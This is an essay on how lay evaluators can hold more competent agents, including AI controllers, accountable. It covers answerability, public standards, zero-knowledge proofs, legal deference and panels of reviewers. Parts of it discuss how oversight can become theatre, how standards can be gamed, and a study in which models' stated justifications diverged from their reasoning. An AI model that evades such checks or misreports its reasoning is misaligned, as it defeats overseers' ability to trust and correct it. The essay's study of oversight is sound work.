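Mark Coeckelbergh, a philosopher of technology, applied a similar idea to AI in *Artificial Intelligence, Responsibility Attribution, and a Relational Justification of Explainability* (2020). He assumes that only humans can be responsible, and argues that the users of an AI system owe an explanation to the people its decisions affect, because responsibility is a relation and those at its receiving end may ask for reasons. Discussions of explainable AI often focus on what users must know to be responsible for a system's effects. Coeckelbergh's argument also justifies explanation where it would not improve anybody's control of the system.

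Baum and colleagues give a more detailed account of who must answer and for what. It concerns AI agents that take many small actions without approval, such as the secretary that kept declining a student's requests for supervision. The duty to answer falls on the principal, the person who delegates the work. Before the system starts, she must set a "normative agenda" that states the system's purposes and limits, the considerations it should weigh, and when it must hand a decision back to a human. Afterwards she inspects what the system did and revises the agenda. If someone is harmed, she answers for whether the agenda was adequate to her role and whether she inspected the system's actions and revised the agenda with enough care.

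They describe standing in terms taken from the legal theorist Wesley Hohfeld. The affected person has a power to oblige the principal to respond, because the agenda was supposed to protect her interests. Their example of the student covered only cases where the answerer lacks knowledge. But if standing depends on whose interests were at stake, the asker's lack of knowledge does not remove it either, so the argument also covers the town council.

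The duty is also strict, meaning that it does not depend on fault. Suppose the secretary exposes a confidential draft in a way that nothing in its earlier behaviour had suggested. David Shoemaker would say that the professor is not answerable, because she had no opportunity in that situation to act on the reasons against the exposure. Baum and colleagues, following earlier work by their co-author Kiener, reply that her earlier opportunity to take precautions against that type of harm is enough to make her answerable. She has to respond even if she turns out to be blameless. The company that supplied the system may also owe an answer. Both can be fully answerable, because responsibility is not a fixed quantity that they must divide.

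In the dam case, this means the farmer no longer has to ask why the controller predicted a fast melt. She can instead ask the manager who set its rules how much weight they gave to her fields, and why they let the controller flood those fields without waking anyone first. A layperson can follow the answers much more easily. But the manager also has to say how he satisfied himself that the melt model was reliable, and the farmer will struggle to judge that part of his answer. Baum and colleagues also limit their account to cases with a single human principal and say that it needs further work before it covers an institution, so the farmer can use it more readily against the manager than against the company.

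### Why specialists should answer to amateurs

Another argument for the duty to answer does not rely on moral claims. *On Accountability and Hierarchy* (Bendor and Swistak, 2024) treats an organisation as a network in which an arrow from one member to another means that the first reviews the second's performance. If everyone in a finite organisation must have a reviewer other than themselves, the chain from reviewer to reviewer must eventually return to someone already on it. A pure hierarchy has no such loops, so it always leaves someone at the top without a reviewer.

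Letting the leaders review each other does not help much. Caesar could review Pompey, Pompey review Crassus, and Crassus review Caesar, but the three together would answer to nobody else. Bendor and Swistak call a group an oligarchy if its members review everyone else, no outsider reviews them, and no smaller group within it fits the same description. They prove that an organisation avoids both oligarchy and rule by one person only if every two members are linked by a cycle of review, so that each answers to the other, directly or through intermediaries. Elections create such cycles on a large scale.

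Bendor and Swistak use the term "Weberian tension", after the sociologist Max Weber, for cases where a reviewer lacks a specialty that the person under review has. A review cycle can avoid this tension only if everyone on it has the same specialties, because each reviewer must have every specialty of the person they review. An organisation whose members have different specialties can therefore keep its cycles only if some people review work they are not trained to do.

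Suppose a dam has one engineer who knows turbines and hydrology, another who knows turbines and concrete, and a technician who knows only turbines. If nobody may review a specialty they lack, both engineers can review the technician but answer to no one themselves. Bendor and Swistak prove more generally that where no single member has mastered all the specialties in an organisation, a system without amateur review is an oligarchy that includes at least one top specialist from each group. They add that the specialists may now be AI agents. If AI systems reviewed only one another, the same result would follow, however capable they were.

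The proof covers who reviews whom, not how well they do it. An arrow in the network could represent a council that decides by coin toss, and Bendor and Swistak acknowledge that their model gains "generality at the expense of granularity". They distinguish easy reviews, for which good information about performance exists, from hard ones. For example, reviewing the director of a veterans' hospital is easier than reviewing the Secretary of State. In *Why the Experts Should Answer to the Amateurs* (Harrison, 2024), Bendor gives the example that people should stop listening to climate scientists whose models are consistently wrong. Early releases from the dam are hard to review because even sound ones flood fields.

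Bendor and Swistak argue that nobody has earned an exemption from review, because as far as anyone knows all normal humans share the same basic processes of reasoning. This is their reply to anyone who might prefer an oligarchy of honest experts to a council that penalises sound releases. The reply is weaker for an AI system whose reasoning surpasses people's, but exempting the specialists would still leave a group that answers to no one else. That supports a duty to answer to amateurs more clearly than it supports letting amateurs impose heavy penalties, which can do harm when the reviewer has little ability to tell sound releases from unsound ones.

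### What asking achieves without a competent verdict

Even if the farmer can't assess the reply, her demand puts the company on record. Before she asked, the company was free to give whatever explanation later suited it. Now it has said that the snow was melting faster than forecast, and it will have to stand by that explanation or say why it changed. Others may use the record later.

She can also bring in facts through her questions. She may know that a culvert marked open on the company's map has been blocked for years, so that water releases the controller treats as harmless end up in her barn. She needs no hydrology to report this, and a competent hydrologist in an office could easily miss it. Baum and colleagues expect inspection to work partly this way, with affected people raising considerations that the principal left out or weighted differently.

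A company that answers the farmer also acknowledges her claim, because it treats the flooding as something it must justify to her, which Darwall's foot-avoider would never do for anyone. This acknowledgment may matter to her even if she learns nothing new from the reply, though it is the hardest of these benefits to distinguish from politeness.

### Is the answer only a ritual?

Suppose the company writes a single letter in January, mentioning melting snow and apologising for the inconvenience, and sends it to the farmers after every release. They find it reassuring, but any other text on the company's headed paper would have reassured them equally. A sceptic can say that the company then owes them only a formality, which doesn't deserve to be called accountability.

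Baum and colleagues also warn that agendas, logs and inspections can turn into "oversight theatre", which satisfies a regulator's checklist without changing what the system does. They claim only that their framework makes this pretence easier to identify, not that it prevents it.

The best reply is that a person can be satisfied with something other than what they are owed. A shopkeeper who owes a child 70 cents in change has not paid if he hands over three shiny pennies, however pleased the child is. The child's inability to count lets the shopkeeper get away with this but doesn't entitle him to do it. Likewise, the company owes the farmers its actual reasons for the release, and a letter written in January can't contain them. If the farmers learned how the company had produced the letter, they could fairly complain that it had fobbed them off. That complaint makes sense only if the company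 owed them more than reassurance.

This case also lacks the benefits of asking, which helps distinguish it from a real hearing. The company commits to nothing in the letter about the night of the flood, and no one reads the farmers' replies, so it doesn't learn about the culvert from them. A layperson can test for some of this by comparing the letters sent after two different floods, or by reporting a fact and seeing whether the next answer takes it into account. Farmers can therefore use Peter's uptake condition as a test here, even though she designed it for peers and they are not peers.

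A more careful company could pass these tests by writing a new, plausible letter each time that mentions the culvert but leaves out the real reason. It would still owe the farmers an answer, just as the shopkeeper would still owe the child money if he gave her convincing counterfeit coins. So the reply succeeds against claim (a), but it doesn't show that the farmers would ever find out what was left out. They would need someone else to check the letter, as a child who can't count needs someone else to check the change.

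## The view that public standards can do the judging

A child who cannot count could still check her change if the shop gave her a card printed with an outline for every coin she was due. She would lay the coins on the outlines and see whether any outline stayed empty. Someone who can count has to make the card, but the child needs no arithmetic to use it.

Accountability might survive a competence gap in much the same way. The evaluator need not follow the agent's reasoning if it can compare the agent's conduct or answer with a public standard, a rule or test fixed in advance and open to all. Suppose hydrologists write a rule that the dam's controller may open the gates early only if the reservoir is more than 70% full and the national weather service forecasts at least 40 millimetres of rain within three days. Any councillor can look up both figures. Suppose 72 of the controller's 80 sound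 releases meet the rule, as do 8 of its 20 unsound ones. A council that applies the rule then accepts 90% of the sound releases and 40% of the unsound ones, so it has 50 points of discriminating power without knowing any hydrology.

The verdict does depend on the quality of the reasons, because the hydrologists chose conditions that sound releases usually meet. The council still needs grounds for trusting the hydrologists, but it can settle that question once, before the flood season, instead of after every flood, when it has the company's letter to consider.

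Standards can apply to the procedure behind a decision, the content of the answer, or the results. These three kinds of standard differ a good deal in how much they leave for the evaluator to judge.

### Judges and leaded petrol

In 1973 the US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) ordered refiners to reduce the lead in petrol in stages, having concluded that lead from exhausts posed "a significant risk of harm" to people in cities, especially children. Refiners and makers of lead additives challenged the order in the D.C. Circuit, the federal appeals court in Washington that hears many of the challenges to national agencies. A panel of three judges struck the order down by two votes to one, but the full court of nine restored it by five to four in *Ethyl Corporation v. Environmental Protection Agency* (1976). In their opinions, the judges also argued about whether they should have been weighing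 the science at all.

Some of that science is easy to follow but hard to weigh. In one neighbourhood, researchers found that women living about 4 metres from a highway had roughly a third more lead in their blood than women living 38 metres away. In another, they found no real difference between women at 33 metres and women at 457 metres. The industry called the study equivocal. The court accepted the EPA's view that the two results were consistent, because lead in the air falls by more than 60% within the first 30 metres, and both groups in the second neighbourhood lived farther away than that.

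Chief Judge David Bazelon voted to uphold the order but thought courts should keep out of such questions. He wrote that review of scientific evidence by "technically illiterate judges is dangerously unreliable", because judges with opposing views can each produce a plausible but simplistic reading of the data. He wanted courts to make agencies follow procedures that expose their reasoning to scientists and the public. Beck (2023), in *Connecticut Yankee in King Rehnquist's Court*, explains that Bazelon had hearings and cross-examination in mind. Judges know how to run a hearing, and the regulated companies know the science well enough to contest the agency's case in one.

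Harold Leventhal, who also voted to uphold the order, thought that Bazelon was giving up. Congress had given agencies wide powers because courts would check that they used them rationally, and Leventhal did not believe a judge could do this "in a vacuum of understanding". Judges had to learn enough to see whether the agency's reasoning was rational, without deciding the technical questions themselves. If it was rational, they had to uphold the decision even if they would have decided otherwise. "Better no judicial review at all than a charade", he wrote. According to Beck, he openly struggled with the technicalities and proposed specialised assistants for judges.

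The votes give Bazelon some support, since judges of one court read the same studies and split almost evenly. Three of the four dissenters said that their disagreement about the legal test was semantic, so the remaining dispute was over the evidence and the EPA's procedure. But a close split is weak evidence of incompetence, because competent scientists might have split too.

### What the Supreme Court left standing

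Bazelon soon applied his approach to nuclear waste. The Atomic Energy Commission had adopted a rule that assigned fixed values to the environmental harm from reactor waste, for use in licensing future plants. The law required the Commission only to announce the proposal, take comments and briefly state its reasons. Beck recounts that it went further, holding a public hearing where a board could question witnesses and allowing an extra thirty days for comments. Bazelon, writing for the D.C. Circuit, sent the rule back anyway. He thought the deciding question was whether the procedures had been enough "to ventilate the issues".

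In *Vermont Yankee Nuclear Power Corp. v. Natural Resources Defense Council* (1978), the U.S. Supreme Court unanimously reversed the appeals court. The Environmental Law Reporter's *Vermont Yankee* (2011) summarises the ruling as requiring courts to accept an agency's procedures once the agency has followed those in the statute, unless there are "extremely compelling circumstances". Justice Rehnquist's practical argument was that if courts could demand more, agencies could not predict what they would have to do, so they would protect themselves by holding something like a full trial every time.

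That ruling gives a lay evaluator a standard that is fixed in advance. Anyone can check the agency's file to see whether it gave notice, took comments and published its reasons. Passing this check is very little evidence that the science was sound. Bazelon's more demanding version would have been a better test of the science, but a judge has to understand a good deal about nuclear waste to know which issues a hearing should have aired. His own opinion shows this difficulty, because much of it criticises the substance of the commission's evidence, including its "extremely vague assurances". He even remarked that it hardly matters whether a court blames the procedure or the record it produced.

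Leventhal's side gained most from the ruling. According to Beck, the D.C. Circuit read it as rejecting only extra procedures and kept reviewing the substance of agencies' reasoning. Beck thinks the Supreme Court meant to stop both. In a 1983 case about car safety, however, the Court held that judges should ask whether an agency considered the important aspects of a problem, dealt with alternatives and gave adequate reasons. *Administrative Law's Fourth Settlement* (Caputo, 2026) says this approach made rationality a matter of procedure, because courts examined how an agency had reasoned more than whether it was right. Courts also hold agencies to the reasons they gave at the time. Even so, judges could find the material too confusing to assess. Caputo quotes a remark attributed to Justice John Paul Stevens during the Court's deliberations on an air pollution case: "When I get so confused,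 I go with the agency."

The most recent major ruling leans further towards deference. A lower court had faulted the environmental review of a planned crude oil railway in Utah for including too little about the project's upstream and downstream effects. The Supreme Court disagreed by eight votes to none, and the majority called its ruling "a course correction of sorts", as quoted by the law firm Fredrikson. According to Columbia Law School's *Seven County Infrastructure Coalition* (2025), courts must now give agencies "substantial deference" on the scope and detail of such reviews, provided that the final decision is "reasonable and reasonably explained".

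A year earlier, in *Loper Bright*, the same Court had told judges to stop deferring to agencies about what statutes mean. Glicksman (2025), in *Seven County Infrastructure Coalition v. Eagle County*, finds it odd that deference is suddenly a "bedrock principle". But the two rulings are consistent with dividing questions by competence, since judges are trained in law and mostly not in environmental science. Caputo instead suggests that the Court favours whatever makes government easier to understand, which deference does where it reduces the paperwork of environmental review.

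"Reasonably explained" is harder to classify than a notice period. A judge can see that an explanation exists and that it replies to the main objections. But Bazelon and Leventhal were divided over judging whether the replies are any good, and the new wording does not settle that question.

### Checking a rule that nobody outside may read

Some procedures are secret for good reasons. A tax office that published its rule for choosing whom to audit would help people evade tax. In *Accountable Algorithms*, Joshua Kroll and colleagues (2017) describe how an outsider who never sees such a rule can verify that an organisation chose it beforehand and followed it. Their method would apply to the dam as follows.

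1. Before the flood season, the company writes its release rule as a computer program, *R*, and picks a long random number, *r*. It feeds both into a hash function, which turns any file into a short string of characters, and publishes the result, *c* = *H*(*R*, *r*). This string is the commitment. Nobody can feasibly work back from *c* to the rule, and the random number stops outsiders from testing guesses. Nor can the company feasibly find a different rule that gives the same string, so it cannot swap rules later.
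2. On the night of the release, the controller commits to its readings of snow and water levels, *x*, in the same way, by publishing *d* = *H*(*x*, *s*) with a new random number *s*.
3. Afterwards the company announces the decision, *y*, with a zero-knowledge proof. This is a proof that it knows a rule and readings that match the two published strings, and that the rule, applied to those readings, gives *y*. The proof reveals nothing else about them.
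4. The council runs a public program that checks the proof.

In a simple kind of zero-knowledge proof, the checker sends random challenges, and a company that falsely claims to have a matching rule has at most a 50% chance of passing each one. Its chance of passing 40 challenges in a row is less than one in a trillion.

The rule's complexity does not matter for this purpose. Even if *R* were a model that no hydrologist understood, the council would still know that the company had not invented it after the flood or made an exception for one farmer's field. Kroll and colleagues call this procedural regularity. In practice, such proofs need far more computing than the decision itself, which limits their use with large models.

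The proof does not show whether the rule is a good one. If the committed rule opens the gates whenever electricity sells above a certain price, the company can truthfully prove that it followed the rule. The council could ask for more, such as a proof that the rule does not use electricity prices, but someone has to think of asking. The method also cannot detect a broken snow sensor, because the commitment only locks in what the sensor reported.

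### What other doctors would have done

English law has a standard for judging the content of professional decisions. In *Bolam v Friern Hospital Management Committee* (1957), a patient broke bones during electroconvulsive therapy. His doctor had not given him a relaxant drug or held him down, and doctors disagreed about both precautions. The judge told the jury that a doctor is not negligent if he acted as "a responsible body of medical men skilled in that particular art" would accept as proper. The jury found for the hospital.

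This test deals with Brewer's problem of equally qualified experts who contradict each other, because the court does not have to decide which side is right or choose between them arbitrarily. If a responsible body of doctors supports what the defendant did, the defendant wins, even if another responsible body would have done the opposite. The court only has to decide whether enough respectable doctors hold the view. This can disadvantage patients, because a common practice can still be bad.

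The House of Lords added a safeguard in *Bolitho v City and Hackney Health Authority* (1997). A two-year-old boy in hospital with breathing difficulties suffered brain damage after a doctor failed to come when nurses called her. The parties disputed whether she would have had to put a tube into his windpipe if she had come. Five experts said any competent doctor would have done so, and three disagreed. The trial judge admitted that the family's argument appealed to him as a layman, but he would not substitute his own opinion for the experts'. The family lost at trial and in the House of Lords. However, Lord Browne-Wilkinson held that a court need not accept an opinion just because experts sincerely hold it. The experts must have weighed the risks against the benefits and reached a conclusion with a logical basis. He expected judges to reject expert opinion on this ground only rarely.

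He gave an example from outside medicine in which a court had done so. Solicitors in Hong Kong customarily handed over a lender's money in return for the other solicitor's promise to deliver the property documents, and one solicitor who had made such a promise ran off with the money. The court found the custom negligent even though almost everyone in the profession followed it, because the risk was obvious and easy to avoid, as a lay judge could see. The *Bolitho* safeguard therefore works best where seeing the flaw does not require specialist knowledge, and it would probably miss an error hidden in the controller's melt model.

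### Reasons that other people can assess

A farmer and a dam company may disagree about what counts as a good reason. The company relies on statistical prediction, and the farmer may think that nobody should flood a field because of a correlation. If each side judges by its own standards, the company will always find its own justification adequate, and the farmer may never accept it. Reuben Binns (2018) addresses this kind of conflict in *Algorithmic Accountability and Public Reason*. Binns draws on public reason, the idea in political philosophy that those who exercise power over others must justify it by standards that all reasonable people could accept, whatever else they believe. The company would then have to explain its system's decisions by shared standards of evidence and fairness.

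Philosophers of public reason disagree about how much it requires. On the weaker version, a reason only has to be intelligible, meaning that other people can see why it counts as a reason for the person who gives it, given that person's own standards. On the stronger version, it has to be accessible, meaning that others can assess it by standards they share. Suppose the controller reports that it opened the gates because an internal risk score passed 0.7. The council understands that a high score is a reason for the controller to open the gates, but cannot tell whether it should be one. If the controller says instead that the release flooded twelve fields and kept two hundred houses dry, the councillors can assess whether that would justify the release, although they still have to find out whether it is true.

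Intelligible reasons give a lay evaluator little help, and there may be few accessible ones. The standards that reasonable people share normally include those of established science, which most people cannot apply themselves. The political theorist Andrew Reid calls this the "expert problem". A melt estimate is accessible in the sense that it can be checked by a public method that anyone could learn in principle, but the farmer who asks in April has not learned it. So either accessible reasons include those that take years of training to assess, which does not help her, or they exclude most of the science on which the decision depends.

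In *Rational Deliberation among Experts and Citizens*, Thomas Christiano (2012) proposes a division of labour that would shrink the problem, much like the one Zhu and colleagues suggest. Citizens choose the aims of policy and the trade-offs between them, and experts work out the means. The town would decide how much farmland it was willing to flood to avoid a given risk to its houses, and the company would answer for whether it had pursued that aim.

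The line between aims and means is hard to maintain because experts make value choices while working on the means. No melt forecast is perfect, so the company has to decide which way to err, and this choice determines who bears the risk even though it looks technical. If the company sets the model to be cautious about the town, the gates may open needlessly ten times for every spill they prevent. A different setting would spare the farms but raise the risk to the houses.

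In *Politics and Expertise* (2021), Zeynep Pamuk argues that scientific advice contains judgements about which questions to study, what to assume and how much evidence is enough, and that the public should be able to scrutinise them. To do this, the council needs to know that the company chose ten needless floods over one missed spill, what would have happened under another setting, and where hydrologists disagree, rather than receive a simplified lesson in hydrology. The council can then object to the ratio, but it cannot confirm that the true figure is ten and not thirty, and public reason gives it no way to do so.

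### Scoring how well a model defends its verdict

A standard for arguments might avoid the expert problem by testing how well a case holds up under questioning rather than whether its conclusion is correct. Henselmans, Prinzhorn and Libert (2026), in *Measuring AI Accountability Through Argumentation Analysis*, tried this on nine language models. They gave each model 200 moral dilemmas with no agreed answer and let it reach any verdict.

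Argumentation theorists have catalogued common patterns of argument, such as arguing from consequences or from an established rule. Each pattern has critical questions that anyone using it should be able to answer. A judge model, Claude Sonnet 4.6, identified the pattern in each response and fitted its critical questions to the dilemma, and the tested model then answered them. Two judge models, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and GPT-5.4, scored whether the tested model's claims were believable, relevant, and together enough to support the conclusion. Where possible, the researchers ran the procedure twice, once on the reasoning the model produced before its verdict and once on the justification it gave afterwards.

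Most models did well. Average scores ran from 0.71 to 0.89 on a scale from 0 to 1, and the judges found an outright failure on at least one criterion in 18.2% of the scored defences. Two models, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Llama 3.3, accounted for about two thirds of these failures. Models failed because their claims together gave too little support, and almost never because the claims were irrelevant. Weak defences were about as long as strong ones but contained more words like "might" and "perhaps". The earlier reasoning was slightly easier to defend than the later justification. Each model whose reasoning the researchers could read used a different pattern of argument in its justification than in its reasoning on at least one dilemma in five.

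The two judges agreed on whether a defence had failed in 89.6% of cases, and a human reviewer settled the rest. So evaluators can apply the standard fairly consistently without an answer key. But two judges can agree and both be wrong, and both judges here were also among the models under test. The researchers checked whether Claude's poor result came from marking its own work, and found that GPT-5.4 failed Claude's defences at nearly the same rate as Claude did.

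The judges in the experiment were also about as capable as the models they judged, so the experiment does not show that a town council could do the scoring. It could not show that better-defended verdicts were better verdicts, because the dilemmas were chosen for having no agreed answer. The result about hedging suggests that a model that admits a real doubt under questioning may score worse than one that hides it, and Henselmans and colleagues acknowledge that their scoring cannot separate a justified qualification from an evasive one. They see a stronger case for using the method as a minimal filter for defences that contradict themselves or rest on false premises. About 2% of the defences contradicted themselves.

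### Judging by results

An evaluator can ignore the agent's reasons and count how often the agent succeeds. People choose builders this way. The method needs a clear measure of success and a large number of cases, larger than most people expect.

Suppose the council wants to know whether one controller, which succeeds 90% of the time, is really better than another that succeeds 80% of the time. It accepts a 5% risk of seeing a difference where none exists, in either direction, and wants an 80% chance of detecting the difference if it is real. The number of cases it needs from each controller is roughly

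*n* = (1.96 + 0.84)² × (0.9 × 0.1 + 0.8 × 0.2) / (0.9 − 0.8)² ≈ 196,

or about 200. The numbers 1.96 and 0.84 come from the normal distribution and correspond to the 5% and the 80%. A dam that makes four early releases a year would need about fifty years to build up such a record, by which time the company would have replaced the controller several times. A bigger difference shows sooner: about 20 cases each are enough to tell 90% from 50%.

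This calculation assumes that the council can tell which releases were sound, but the council sees only how they turned out. If 70% of sound releases and 40% of unsound ones turn out well, a controller whose releases are sound 90% of the time will have good outcomes in 67% of cases, and one whose releases are sound 80% of the time will have them in 64%. To detect that three-point gap, the council would need about 3,900 releases from each controller.

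Track records cannot be used to judge rare acts. To be 95% confident that a controller causes a disaster in fewer than one release in a thousand, the council would have to watch about 3,000 releases without one. Track records therefore suit agents that repeat the same task many times with quick, visible results, such as a system that sorts post or approves small refunds. They are of little use for judging the single decision that people most want explained. A record also describes a class of decisions, so a controller with an excellent record may still have had a bad reason on the night in question.

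Some failures do show up in a single case, because the standard concerns something plain. At the Australian hearing of October 2026 on the breach of Medicare, the country's public health insurance scheme, legislators could judge OpenAI's delay in reporting without judging its technology. They needed to know when the company learned of the breach and when it reported it, and they needed a view about how long is too long. A company can reply that it needed time to establish what had happened, and legislators may then have to understand the technology to assess that reply. A fixed deadline would rule out this defence, but it would also lead to some hasty reports. Judging the delay would not tell legislators whether the company had good reasons for building or running its systems as it did.

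### Conforming without being right

When a standard is easy to check, an agent can usually meet it and still act badly. In 1871 a speeding locomotive ran into a stationary passenger train at Revere, near Boston, and 29 passengers died. According to Caputo, an investigation found that the railway company "had broken no existing law". A council that had a list of the railway laws then in force but knew nothing else about railways would have had to approve the company's conduct.

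The company was nevertheless liable for negligence. Negligence is also a public standard, but a loose one that requires reasonable care. Because the court decided what reasonable care meant on a railway, the standard could cover a kind of accident that no legislator had foreseen. The dam rule, by contrast, uses two figures that need no interpretation, and for that reason it lets through 8 unsound releases and condemns 8 sound ones. If the council punishes every breach, the controller may keep the gates shut on a night when the reservoir is 68% full and opening them would be right. A loose standard makes fewer of these errors than a tight one, but only if whoever applies it can do the judging that a tight standard makes unnecessary.

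New kinds of reasons make this worse. If the controller discovered that soil temperature in January predicts floods in April, and no hydrologist had noticed, a release on this basis would fail a test like *Bolam*, because no responsible body of hydrologists would support it. The further an agent's reasoning surpasses its evaluators', the more often this will happen. The scoring method of Henselmans and colleagues could instead be too lenient. It has prepared critical questions for thirteen patterns of argument. When an argument fits none of them, the judge model picks from a longer list that may not supply any questions, so an unfamiliar argument could go unchallenged.

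Caputo proposes a partial remedy for government agencies, which reported more than 3,600 uses of AI in the latest federal inventory. Each agency would keep a dossier on the purpose, tests and versions of every system it uses in its decisions. If an update changed a system enough to amount to changing the rule it applies, the agency would have to go through a public process again. Courts would defer to agencies that had audited their systems properly. Renewing the standard when the agent changes is a sensible response to the soil-temperature problem, as long as somebody can recognise which changes matter. Caputo says the framework still needs testing.

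The dossier would also be one more document that an agency writes with a court in mind. Caputo argues that the existing requirements already lead to "defensive documentation". When the EPA last revised its limit for fine particles in the air, it took three years to change one number. It processed 700,000 comments and published 200 pages of explanation with the rule, although the statute calls for a "concise general statement" of the rule's basis and purpose. Some of those pages no doubt answer serious objections, but the explanation is too long for the lay readers whom the requirement to give reasons was meant to serve. A court that checks whether each objection has a reply will still find that it does.

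The same can happen with a single figure. Suppose the dam rule had relied on the company's own rain forecast instead of the weather service's. The company could raise its forecasts on nights when it wanted to run the turbines, so that 17 of the 20 unsound releases met the rule instead of 8. The council would check the same two numbers just as carefully, but its discriminating power would drop from 50 points to 5. The paperwork would not reveal this. Someone would have to compare the forecasts with the rain that fell, and know enough about forecasting to tell chance errors from deliberate ones.

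## The view that competent reviewers can judge on others' behalf

The town council could ask a hydrologist from another valley to compare the dam company's forecasts with the rain that fell. She could also read the controller's explanation for each early release, recalculate the melt estimate and look for options the controller passed over. She would be a third-party reviewer, someone competent who judges the agent's reasons on behalf of people who cannot. The council would still demand an answer and decide any penalty, but it would rely on her to say whether the reasons were sound.

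Unlike a written rule, a reviewer can handle cases that nobody foresaw, such as a release based on soil temperatures in January, because she can examine the data behind the idea. But the council must then decide whether to believe her, so she helps only if the council can judge her more easily than it can judge questions about snow.

Choosing a competent reviewer doesn't have to be much easier than judging the explanations directly. Suppose one hydrologist accepts 90% of sound explanations and 10% of unsound ones, while another accepts 90% of both. A council that chose between them by tossing a coin would on average accept 90% of sound explanations and 50% of unsound ones, a gap of 40 percentage points. If the council could achieve a gap of only 5 points by reading the explanations itself, it would do far better to toss the coin. This advantage disappears if the company chooses, because it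 has a strong incentive to hire the hydrologist who accepts nearly everything.

The philosopher Onora O'Neill, in *What makes a Good Auditor?*, describes audit as indirect evidence of how well institutions do their jobs. People can judge a neighbour's promises from long acquaintance, but they seldom know the staff of a bank or a hospital and may not understand the work. An audit can give managers a reason to behave well, because a bad report has consequences for them, and it can help outsiders decide whom to trust. O'Neill thinks many systems of accountability fail at one or both of these tasks. For example, a thorough report might frighten managers into improving but not help the public decide whom to trust, because only specialists can understand it.

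O'Neill also separates trust from trustworthiness. In a 2007 British poll, 90% said they generally trusted doctors to tell the truth, and 18% said the same of journalists. The poll measured attitudes to whole professions, but a patient choosing a surgeon needs evidence about that surgeon. Good evidence is hard to get because, as she points out, untrustworthy people have to hide their untrustworthiness.

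### Choosing between two hydrologists

Suppose the company hires its own hydrologist, who defends the release that the council's hydrologist condemned. In *Experts*, the philosopher Alvin Goldman (2001) asks whether a novice can have good grounds for believing one expert over another without becoming an expert. Some philosophers hold that we may accept what people tell us unless we have a reason not to. Goldman replies that this does not help here, because the council cannot accept both reports.

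Goldman gives an example in which a listener does have evidence about a speaker's reliability. You are sitting in a parked car with your eyes closed while someone nearby describes the passing cars. You have some reason to believe him. Then you open your eyes and see that he is blindfolded and facing away from the road. You can discount his reports without having seen any of the cars. Jurors who did not see a crime can likewise find out whether a witness was there and how good her eyesight is. Goldman asks whether similar checks exist for intellectual experts.

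Experts can check each other in a way that novices can't. Goldman takes the idea that scientists calibrate their colleagues from Philip Kitcher, a philosopher of science. A scientist compares a colleague's claims with her own beliefs about the subject, or asks other scientists she has already checked in this way. The council can't start this process because it has no view of its own about snowmelt.

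An evaluator who cannot judge experts' reasons has to use other kinds of evidence. Holst and Molander's *Public deliberation and the fact of expertise* takes four from Goldman: how well each expert argues, whether other experts agree, each expert's past record, and signs of interest or bias. It finds that all four have problems when the competence gap is large, though some more than others.

Arguments are the least reliable guide to a reviewer's competence because, as Brewer pointed out, a layperson may catch a self-contradiction but will miss most other errors. Past records are more reliable where anyone can see the results. If a hydrologist has published forecasts of river levels for ten years, the council can compare them with the marks on the bridge. It cannot check her past reviews of other people's reasoning this way, because somebody competent would have to say which of those reviews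 were right.

An expert's interests are the easiest to check. Councillors can find out who pays a hydrologist and whether she hopes to work for the dam company. But her interests don't establish whether she is right or how much she knows. Holst and Molander add that financial interests are easier to detect than subtler biases, especially biases shared by everyone in a field.

Agreement among experts looks promising as a guide because anyone can count how many share a view. According to Holst and Molander, Goldman thinks the numbers matter only if the experts reached their conclusions independently. Ten hydrologists who repeat a professor's opinion without looking at the data add little to what the professor said. In *When experts disagree*, Coady accepts that counting experts is often a bad idea but argues that Goldman's principle about non-independent opinions is not true in general. A hydrologist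 who hasn't examined this release may still know which of her colleagues do careful work, so her choice of whom to follow could give the council information it could not have found alone.

When the gap is large, then, the evaluator is left mostly with evidence about people and visible outcomes. The council can use this evidence to exclude a reviewer paid by the company or one whose forecasts keep failing. It will help much less in choosing between two honest hydrologists with good records, the case that led Brewer to compare a lay verdict with a coin toss.

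### When reviewers share a blind spot

The council might hire several reviewers instead of choosing one. Suppose three hydrologists read the explanation for an unsound release, and each misses the flaw 20% of the time. If their mistakes are independent, all three miss it 0.8% of the time (0.2 × 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.008).

Now suppose that all three learned the same melt model, which handles rain on frozen ground badly, and that this shared blind spot causes half of each one's misses. In 10% of cases the blind spot matters and all three miss the flaw together. In the other 90%, each misses it independently with a probability of 0.1 / 0.9, or about 11%. The chance that all three miss it is therefore

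0.1 + 0.9 × 0.11³ ≈ 0.101,

or about 10%, which is more than twelve times as high as before. Each hydrologist is exactly as good as in the first case. Of the controller's 20 unsound releases, a single reviewer would let through about four, and these three together would let through about two.

A panel can gain more from a weaker reviewer who makes different mistakes than from any number of strong reviewers who make the same ones. Hiring a hundred more hydrologists with the same training could not bring the share of flaws the panel misses below 10%. Adding a fourth reviewer who missed 40% of flaws, independently of the others, would bring it down to about 4%. That reviewer might be a retired dam operator who has never used a melt model but remembers what rain does to frozen fields.

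More reviewers also raise more false alarms. If each reviewer wrongly objects to 10% of sound releases, again independently, and the council condemns every release that anyone objects to, it will condemn 27% of sound releases with three reviewers and 34% with four. The council would do better to treat an objection as a reason to examine the release again.

Both panels of three would often be unanimous, so the council can't tell from their verdicts which kind it has hired. But it can ask the hydrologists where they trained, which model they use and whether they talked to each other before reporting. A layperson can understand the answers, but would need to know some hydrology to tell which differences in training matter.

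### Arrangements that make reviewers more reliable

Holst and Molander think a democracy should put less effort into identifying good experts one at a time and more into institutions that keep experts honest and careful. They group the available mechanisms by what each one acts on.

Some safeguards act on experts' behaviour. Scientific communities have norms about evidence and criticism, and governments can add laws and guidelines that require experts to use scientific methods where these exist, state their arguments and publish their background material. An authority can also review how its experts have performed and stop appointing those with bad records or a stake in the matter. Punishing sloppy work is another option, though Holst and Molander say it raises hard moral and legal questions.

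Others can check experts' judgements by questioning the experts. Fellow specialists are the obvious choice for this, but Holst and Molander would also include people from other disciplines, civil servants, interested groups, parliament and the public. Questioners can ask an expert to defend her main assumptions, explain her model's limits and present alternatives. Holst and Molander think it is especially important to make experts explain what they do not know, because experts tend to be overconfident.

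The remaining mechanisms act on the conditions in which experts work. Someone reasoning alone tends to look for arguments that support what she already thinks, so Holst and Molander consider single-author expert reports very risky. Groups do better if their members think differently, but a like-minded group can make things worse by reinforcing the error its members share. The three hydrologists with the same melt model show one way this can happen.

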